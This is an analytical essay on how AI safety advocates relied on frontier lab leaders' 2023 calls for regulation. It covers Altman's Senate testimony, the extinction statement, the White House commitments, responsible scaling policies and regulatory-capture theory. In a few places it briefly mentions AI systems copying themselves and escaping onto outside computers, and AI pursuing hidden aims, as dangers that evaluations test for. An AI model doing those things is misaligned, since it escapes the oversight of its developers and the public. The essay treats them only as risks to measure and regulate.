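# AI safety advocates' reliance on lab leaders' calls for regulation in 2023

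## What the lab leaders said and signed in 2023

In 2023 the heads of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, asked governments for regulation. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the United States Senate that developers of very powerful models should need a licence. He and his counterparts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Seven companies made public safety promises at the White House, and four of them then founded an industry body for AI safety.

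AI safety advocates are people and groups outside company management who press for policies to reduce catastrophic or extinction-level risk from AI. Many of them cited what lab leaders said and signed in 2023 as evidence that the danger was real and that regulation was achievable. This reliance became controversial in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made such promises binding. Critics suspected that the companies either wanted rules that would shut out rivals or planned to weaken any rule that might bind them.

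Much of the dispute is about what kind of rule a company has asked for. A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by a penalty, liability in court, or an official's power to stop the activity. Licensing is a strong version, in which a developer needs a government permit to train or release a model above a set level and the government can withdraw the permit. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law, though a company that breaks one may harm its reputation or lose customers.

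### Altman's testimony of 16 May

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 16 May, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley questioned three witnesses about AI: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published the same day, is a rush record of the whole hearing. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

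Altman was cautious in his opening statement, saying that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. His written statement was even looser. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) proposed "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives for companies to comply in full. Registration is looser than licensing because a developer only has to tell the government what it is doing, without waiting for permission. He also asked for safety standards that a broad range of experts and organisations could keep revising, and for international cooperation on licensing.

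He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could take the licence away, and it would make sure that licence holders met safety standards.
- Those standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
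- Independent experts would audit the models, so that the public did not have to take the word of the company or the agency.

Senator Lindsey Graham had already put the licensing idea to Altman more bluntly. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and that an AI company would have a reason to behave if an agency could put it out of business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

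Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, and Altman told her that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it to apply as AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but he did not know how far off that was. By that answer, no product OpenAI was then selling would have needed a licence.

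Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, and offhand suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted a lighter framework below the line for startups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a burden OpenAI could carry might be too much for a smaller company. He did not ask for a full exemption, since a smaller model could still do great harm.

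Montgomery argued instead for what IBM called precision regulation, which meant regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk to people was greatest, rather than the technology itself. When Graham asked her whether the country should have a dedicated agency, she said "I don't think so", and on licences she said only "some of them potentially, yes". She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that she did not want to slow down action on present risks. She later softened, answering "Oh, absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency.

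Marcus supported an agency and wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. But he warned Welch about regulatory capture, in which the government might appear to act while the burden of the rules only kept small players out. Hawley distrusted agencies because, in his view, they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be a good thing. Near the end, Blumenthal said that plenty of industries tell Congress they favour rules and then dislike every actual rule, but that he sensed a genuine willingness in these witnesses.

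### The extinction statement of 30 May

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." On the page hosting the statement, the organisation said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the gravest risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. The statement contains no policy proposal, so someone could sign it and still oppose a licence, an agency or a pause.

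The statement drew attention for its signatories, who included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's list also includes Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, were among the academics who signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta, another large developer, had not.

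The Center for AI Safety is a fairly typical AI safety advocate. It describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, used the press release to call for guardrails and new institutions before more advanced systems arrived. People in his position had no authority over what OpenAI or Google trained and sold. Many company researchers shared the worry, and some, such as David Silver and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, signed the same one-sentence statement, but they worked for an employer with products to ship.

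AI ethics groups were also outside the companies. They worked mostly on harms that AI systems were already causing, such as biased hiring and intrusive surveillance, and many thought talk of extinction distracted from these harms. The two camps' concerns partly overlapped, since Hendrycks's release also called for action on misinformation and malicious use.

Not everyone who worried about advanced AI wanted what Altman wanted. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Marcus, who signed it, told the Senate hearing that about 27,000 people had done so. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. According to Hendrix, he cared more about audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model must meet before training than about a fixed-length pause, though he expected that some future discovery would call for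 a pause.

### The White House commitments of July

In May, the Biden administration called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full text (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023) contains eight promises.

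| Subject | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Testing | To have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangers ("red-teaming"), including help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias |
| Sharing information | To work toward exchanging information with each other and with governments on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards |
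| Security | To guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by limiting access to staff who need it and watching for insider threats |
| Reports of flaws | To reward outsiders who find and report unsafe behaviour, through bounties, contests or prizes |
| Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images, and tools for checking whether a piece came from the company's own system |
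| Public reporting | To publish, for each significant new model, the safety tests, the limits of its performance, its proper uses and its risks to society |
| Research on social harm | To give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy |
| Public benefit | To support AI work on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and the training of students and workers |

Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than anything on the market in July 2023. The text lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as the models to be exceeded, and DALL-E 2 for images. So the promises on testing and public reports created no new duty for the models that the companies were already selling. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, called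 this explicit focus on frontier models notable. In his answer to Hirono two months before the promises, Altman had also reserved the strict regime for systems that did not yet exist.

The wording varies in firmness. The companies would "commit to" red-teaming but only "work toward" sharing information. They promised to test for dangerous capabilities, but the text sets no result at which a company must hold a model back, which would have been the most restrictive part of Altman's plan for Kennedy. The text also contains no deadlines or penalties, and because it provides for no inspector, outsiders later had to work out for themselves which promises the companies had kept.

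The White House called the companies' promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

Five days later, on 26 July, four of the seven companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Frontier Model Forum, the kind of body that their promise on sharing information called for. In a joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they gave it four aims: to advance research on AI safety, to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the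 first year they planned a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models, and secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks.

Membership was open to organisations that built and released frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to join in the work. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes every released model. An advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds would help guide strategy. The founding companies would settle the charter and funding, and a working group and executive board would lead the effort. The announcement describes no procedure for checking whether members keep their commitments or for disciplining those that do not.

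Lobbying is not among the Forum's listed aims, but some observers expected it. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be ...* (Confino, 2023), published in Fortune that day, described the Forum as a trade organisation with a hand in crafting new regulations, and perhaps the first true AI lobby.

### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Marcus and Hawley both talked about capture at the Senate hearing, but the word has more than one meaning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". That covers nearly all successful lobbying, good or bad. The narrower accusation against AI companies is that industry influence leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. This can happen in two ways that require opposite remedies.

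In entry-barrier capture, established firms gain strict rules that keep competitors out. The classic source is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who treated regulation as a product that businesses try to buy from politicians. He thought firms usually prefer a barrier to a subsidy because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of his examples was the state requirement that beauticians hold a licence, which protects existing salons from new competitors. The requirement may also protect customers from bad work, and Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler's evidence could not rule out that explanation.

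In corrosive capture, industry weakens, delays or prevents rules that would bind it. Suppose a town's restaurant owners persuade the council to halve kitchen inspections. The hygiene code remains law, but the town enforces it less. Moss and Carpenter, two Harvard scholars of regulation, think this kind of industry pressure is probably now considerably more common than industry efforts to expand regulation.

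Both kinds of capture are easier to allege than to prove. In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) discuss the charge that the federal offshore-drilling regulator had been a rubber stamp for BP before the Gulf oil spill of 2010. They find such charges plausible, but compare them to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before. The argument makes the son a suspect, but it is not nearly enough to convict him.

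AI has features that make regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* lists fast innovation, resources concentrated in a few firms, and regulators who know much less than the industry and so rely on companies with a stake in the outcome for expertise. Kennedy began his questions at the hearing by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI. After Altman described the tests a model should have to pass, Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether anyone was qualified to administer such rules. Altman offered to send recommendations.

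## Why safety advocates treated lab leaders as allies, and how far they relied on them

Critics who say that AI safety advocates relied on the labs in 2023 can mean that advocates quoted lab leaders as evidence of danger, that they expected the companies to back legislation, or that they needed the companies for access, jobs or money. The quoting is well documented. One frank admission and some weaker signs suggest that advocates expected the companies to back legislation. The best evidence about money comes from what a few influential people disclosed about themselves.

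### How much reliance there was

The Center for AI Safety headed its press release on the extinction statement "Top AI Scientists Warn", but began its list of notable signatories with "CEOs of top AI labs", ahead of Hinton, Bengio and the academics who wrote the standard textbooks. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He wanted to correct what he saw as a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" were worried.

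Others quoted Altman on policy. The day after his Senate testimony, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank with a project on AI safety, offered reporters a comment from its fellow Josh Wallin, who stressed the need for a useful regulatory regime and pointed to Altman's support for licensing. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on the post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* approved of Altman's proposed tests for dangerous capabilities, because people in policy could easily see that a model able to copy itself was a serious problem. The commenter could agree with this proposal without trusting Altman.

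In August 2024, *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, described the industry's campaign against SB 1047. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version recalled conversations in 2022 and early 2023 about whether industry would support regulation. "Perhaps I and some others were naive," the reader wrote. They had believed that if governments grew worried, some of the companies that acknowledged the risks, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, would end up supporting common-sense rules. The reader thought this was "a fairly commonly-held opinion within AI safety circles" and part of the reason people gave for supporting those companies in the first place.

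This is one person's memory, written after a disappointment, so it is weak evidence of how common the belief was. The belief also concerned only some companies, and Anthropic's later conduct partly supported it. Statements from 2023 are less explicit. In September the Center for AI Safety described in its newsletter a Senate meeting with the heads of more than a dozen AI companies. Senator Chuck Schumer, who organised it, had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that "every single person raised their hands". The newsletter reported an encouraging sign, but this does not show that the Center was counting on anyone's support for a bill.

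Dependence is harder to measure because it took several forms. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, October 2023), he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had spent much of the previous few months helping to get companies to adopt their own safety policies. One reader told him he had "a huge amount of clout" over hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. Another wondered how far his conflicts of interest explained his preference for company policies over an immediate pause.

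Karnofsky's post is not what one would expect from someone speaking for a company, though it was fair to wonder whether he was. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at above 10 per cent if developers built advanced AI soon on the current path, and said that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop developing it. He did become more closely tied to the labs later, joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and leading the rewriting of its safety policy (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

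Other people had ties both to the labs and to organisations outside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who argued for the same company policies that autumn, had moved from a non-profit research institute to Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which made a case for regulating the most capable models, had 24 authors. The two corresponding authors were at GovAI and the Brookings Institution, both outside the industry, but a note to the author list discloses contract work for OpenAI. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, studied whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves, and it also designed safety policies for companies to adopt. Such a group needs the companies to keep talking to it. These ties meant that some of the people best placed to criticise the labs had something to lose by doing so, though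 they don't prove that anyone softened a view to please a lab.

Many advocates had no such attachment to lab leaders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the March letter calling for a pause, and Roose noted that few people at the leading labs signed it. Holly Elmore organised protests against AI companies. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she described one outside Meta as the first AI safety protest in the United States, or at least the first at Meta. Larsen (2023), writing from a new advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, proposed a plan for government oversight in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*. In a LessWrong thread, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said in 2026 that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's safety policy. A reader there asked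 whether anyone could find him saying so in advance.

Even the Center for AI Safety, which gave the chief executives such prominence, did not want to leave safety to them. Before Altman testified, it complained in *AI Safety Newsletter #3* that AI developers could ignore government guidance, and welcomed the prospect of "a solution with more teeth". In 2024 it argued in *AISN #36* that binding legal requirements were necessary, citing two former OpenAI board members who thought that AI companies could not govern themselves. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Quoting lab leaders was common, and some people went further and expected the companies to help pass laws. The people helping to write the companies' own policies relied on lab leaders most heavily.

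### Who could get a hearing in Congress

The argument for treating lab leaders as allies started from safety advocates' political weakness. Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and non-profits received $144 million in 2022, four times the level of 2020. He compares that with roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023 alone. Safety groups had few lobbyists, and their central worry still sounded like science fiction to many people, whereas Altman could get senators to listen for an afternoon.

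The senators seemed receptive. In a report on the May hearing for its clients, the law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency and said their positions echoed Altman's testimony. That does not show that Altman persuaded them, since they spoke at the same hearing and Graham made his own comparison with nuclear power plants.

People outside the labs could also reach Congress. Marcus had testified beside Altman in May. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, alongside Amodei. Russell told the senators that systems that break the rules should come off the market, and that "we need real regulation and a pervasive culture of safety". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* also highlighted a witness's remark that there was "no doubt" the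 country would need an agency. According to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal opened that hearing by saying he wanted to write "real laws, enforceable laws".

Within ten weeks of Altman's appearance, scientists who did not run AI companies were asking the same senators for at least as much regulation as he had. Altman may have made senators more willing to listen to them, as a defender of the strategy could argue, but the timing could also have a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made senators more willing to listen to everyone, including Altman. Hinton, who had left Google in May so that he could speak freely, hardly needed OpenAI's help to get their attention.

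The lab leaders' main advantage over Bengio and Russell as messengers was that they could speak for a company. When a senator worries that a rule will wreck an industry, it helps if the head of a leading firm says that his firm could operate under it. This advantage was useful only if the lab leaders meant what they said.

### A warning against interest

A company's warning about its own product is more believable than a rival's, because the company stands to lose sales by giving it and so probably has a reason to think it is true. Lab leaders seemed to be giving this kind of warning in 2023. Roose remarked on their "unusual position" of arguing that a technology they were racing to build posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation. Hendrycks thought their warnings were useful because they countered the belief that only outsiders and eccentrics were afraid.

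The inference depends on how much lab leaders stood to lose by giving the warning. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that someone can send without losing anything or committing to anything. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same outcome, but nobody knew whether AI companies and the public wanted the same rules.

Lab leaders risked little by making a general call for regulation in the spring of 2023. Congress was not considering a bill that would have required OpenAI to get a license, and Altman had said that his scheme was not meant for the models of the day. Some critics thought the warnings were worth money to the companies. Lovely quotes Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a group focused on present harms, who saw talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action in the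 present. If she was right, the warning was in the companies' interest, and the comparison with the car maker fails.

Some invented numbers show how little such a call could tell a listener about future lobbying. Suppose a senator thinks it equally likely that a given lab would accept a binding rule or fight it. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the labs that would accept a rule make speeches in favour of regulation, and that 80 per cent of the labs that would fight one make the same speeches, because the speeches are good publicity. On hearing a speech, the senator should raise the estimate that the lab would accept a rule from 50 per cent to about 53:

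0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Suppose the lab endorses a particular bill with penalties in it. Perhaps 60 per cent of labs that would accept regulation would do that, and only 10 per cent of the others. The estimate then rises to about 86 per cent. The size of the change depends on the gap between how often the two kinds of lab would take a given action, and for a speech in 2023 that gap was probably small.

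Schumer's show of hands could not help anyone tell a company that would support a law from one that would not, because everyone in the room raised a hand. The extinction statement was better evidence. Meta's leaders did not sign it, so a signature did distinguish people who publicly took the danger seriously from people who did not, but it did not indicate what law a signer would accept. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Two years later, Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on safety transparency, and OpenAI opposed it, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025).

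Defenders of the strategy can concede most of this and still argue that the lab leaders were sincere. A person can believe that a technology is dangerous and also oppose a law that would make her own company pay for the damage. Lovely thinks this is roughly what happened. He is harsh on the industry, and the line under the headline of *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) says that the industry's leaders want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them". But he also thinks that they "genuinely think that their products could be really powerful/dangerous", and that they fought SB 1047 partly because no firm wants more liability. Hendrycks's remark that some of them had voiced the same fears in private supports the view that they were sincere, although he is reporting on people whose signatures he had sought.

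On this view, advocates were justified in quoting Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as evidence that informed people took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but not in concluding that OpenAI or Google would support a bill. This seems right, and it also means the lab leaders mattered less, because Hinton and Bengio were giving the same warning without a product to sell.

The other, more hard-headed answer is that an advocate does not need a company to be sincere. Once the company has made a promise in public, a legislator can put that promise in a bill and, if the company objects, ask why.

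### From a company's promise to a law

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, made this argument. CalMatters (2024) reported that he described the bill's purpose as putting into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. He told NPR (2024) that he was "simply asking them to do the testing they've agreed to do". The commenter who admitted having been naive still thought some companies might come to support regulation "out of fear of looking super unreasonable".

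The most developed version of the idea concerned responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. Under an RSP, a company states in advance what protections each dangerous ability in a model would require, and agrees to stop releasing or enlarging its models if those protections are not ready. ARC Evals described these policies in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). One of its examples was a model that could help a would-be terrorist develop a biological weapon. A company that could not keep users from getting that help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would have to stop developing further models of that kind until it could.

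Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were much more specific than the White House commitments, which set no test result at which a company had to hold back. Anthropic adopted the first RSP in September 2023. METR hoped that more companies would follow within months, that outsiders would criticise the policies and improve them, and that regulators could then draw on the tested procedures and hire the people who had run them. METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it strengthened that passage in October after readers worried that it would seem to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

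Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals, gave the fullest account of how a company policy might help bring about a law. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that such policies give lawmakers information about what companies can already do, give officials procedures to build on, and make it seem normal that serious precautions might be necessary. He thought a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. But he did not expect every company to adopt one or submit to adequate oversight, and he thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

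Karnofsky's argument was more about coalitions. People who thought catastrophe was near and people who thought it far-fetched could both agree that a company should stop if tests showed its model had a very dangerous ability. He thought a conditional pause would be easier to agree on than an immediate one, and could make well-designed regulation easier to pass. He also expected the best regulation to be very hard to design, and liked the idea of someone making a first attempt and learning from its faults. He wanted the eventual law to be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

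In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) described how voluntary commitments could lead to regulation. Labs would promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would see the system working and use it as the basis for "hard regulation". Later, once researchers had learned to check what a model was really trying to do, governments would make those checks compulsory too. Hubinger called voluntary commitments one of the most historically effective starting points for regulation, but gave no historical case. He reasoned that governments are good at dealing with cases where 80 per cent of an industry follows a standard and the other 20 per cent goes ahead without it.

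Hubinger also explained why companies would agree. The strictest conditions applied only to more powerful future models, and labs would give up possible future profits much more readily than present ones. That is a sensible negotiating tactic, but it is also the reason to doubt the promise, since a company that agrees while the lost profits are far off may change its mind when they are immediate. The plan therefore depended on governments acting before then.

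Advocates were also working to bring that about. In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, announced SB 294, an outline bill that would have required labs to "practice responsible scaling". Developers of the most advanced models would have had to tell the state what dangers they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would have assessed the plans and carried out audits, and companies would have faced strong liability for foreseeable harm. The Alignment Research Center advised on the bill, and Christiano endorsed it in the announcement. He was also promoting the voluntary company policies, which lacked the bill's enforcement. SB 294 was a statement of intent that could not become law in that form, and Wiener planned to introduce a full bill the next year.

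A commenter on Christiano's post thought that the whole approach supported regulatory capture. In the commenter's view, Anthropic had invented its own framework, ignored more established methods of managing risk, and could now lobby governments to enforce that framework, which would create a perception of safety while the company kept scaling. Karnofsky had seen a version of this danger, that governments might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" instead of doing something more ambitious. He answered that legislators would treat company policies as a minimum if the public wanted strong rules, and that the policies would be better than nothing if it did not.

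That answer works only if the policies do not weaken the demand for rules. Karnofsky judges a policy like Anthropic's a bonus given low demand, but if a senator relaxes because the policy exists, it has helped to create that low demand. Christiano recognised that this was crucial and said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder. His evidence that they did not was his impression of what people with more policy experience believed, though not much better evidence was available in 2023.

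There is more evidence now, and it is mixed. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and with helping to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All three require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, and *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, traces SB 53 to recommendations from a group of experts whom Governor Newsom had convened. Still, the main duty in SB 53 is to publish a safety plan of the kind that several labs already had, so a legislature did turn something like a voluntary practice into law.

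The more demanding part of the plan has not worked. Anthropic says that safety discussions have "yet to gain meaningful traction" at the federal level. In early 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post saw no likely way to get 80 per cent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise that it would pause alone if it could not keep risks low. Its main justification, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, was that less careful rivals would take the lead if it slowed down alone. Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, acknowledged that regulators might now regard the companies' recommendations as "just cheap talk", but replied that no company would have paused unilaterally anyway and that regulators might as well know it.

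He also thinks that requirements to have a policy of this kind now make up a substantial part of the most promising legislation, but that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down, so it is much easier to pass a law requiring what developers already do. He now puts more hope in persuading companies to take more precautions that do not slow them down, which governments can then make compulsory. Such laws can stop a company from abandoning its precautions and make its rivals match them, but they leave out the precautions that every company finds too expensive.

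## The objection that licensing would shut out competitors

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leading AI companies of asking for regulation to shut out competitors. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he told the Financial Times. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, a top prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, so lab leaders could not dismiss him as ignorant of the technology. He thought some of the companies had a "superiority complex" and believed only they could develop AI safely. He also thought the danger was remote. He said regulating the most advanced models now was like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them.

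At the end of the month, LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in a post on X, writing that they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he aimed the post at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who were outside the companies, and argued that their warnings gave corporate lobbyists ammunition. He feared that regulation would wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies on the American West Coast and in China in control.

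"I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," Hassabis said two days later in an interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he worried about present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He wanted to start discussing rules well before "some of these dangerous things happening".

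That is a good reason for a sincere person to want rules early, but it does not answer LeCun's point about competition, because a rule could reduce every risk on Hassabis's list and still protect Google from rivals. Hassabis also said that misuse raised a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", and LeCun feared restrictions on access.

Andrew Ng made a similar accusation that autumn. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind, and had taught Altman at Stanford. As Business Insider reported, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of human extinction. He thought this fear could lead to licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting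 Some Long Overdue Blowback*. He did not oppose all regulation, and said any necessary rules should be thoughtful.

LeCun's employer, Meta, also had money at stake. It released its Llama models for others to use and build on, and a rule against releasing powerful models openly would have hurt it more than OpenAI, which kept GPT-4 closed. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a sort of operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones, and then earn money from additional services. But it added that LeCun could work almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself, so he probably believed what he said.

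Defenders of Altman and Hassabis say much the same about them. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* recommends equal scepticism toward companies that lobby for regulation and those that lobby against it. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether LeCun was right, which depends on who would gain from a licence and how.

### How an industry can gain from regulation

The economic theory behind the accusation is Stigler's. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, tried to explain why governments so often pass rules that help a few companies at everyone else's expense. His model works roughly like this:

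1. A government can force people to do things, and a company cannot. An industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices.
2. Existing firms usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, which they would have to share with newcomers. American oil refiners got import quotas, for example, at a cost to the public that Stigler put at $5 billion a year or more.
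3. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses only a little. Voters choose representatives who decide hundreds of issues, so hardly anyone finds it worthwhile to study oil quotas.
4. The companies have a great deal at stake, so they do study the issue. They offer politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and help with fund-raising. A legislator who refuses ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent.
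5. Legislators therefore often give the industry the rule it wants, and the regulator then keeps newcomers out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. A licence controls entry effectively because working without one is a crime.

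His study of trucking is closer to the AI debate, because it concerns a rule with an obvious public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damaged roads, but they also took business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though the same load did the same damage to the road. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer and so less threatened by trucks, and where the roads were better. The limits therefore seem to have reflected both the condition of the roads and the interests of the railways, and a safety rule for AI could likewise reflect both safety concerns and the interests of established companies.

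Stigler also described limits to what an industry can get from regulation, one being that politicians give small firms more weight than the market does. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. He also tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier when it was larger and more concentrated in cities, but admitted that the results were "not robust".

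Econlib's *Beware calls for AI regulation* raised this objection to Altman's Senate testimony. It argued that OpenAI could protect its profits either by continually improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. The essay described Altman's licensing agency and safety tests as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry." Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* records that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a similar licensing idea soon after the testimony.

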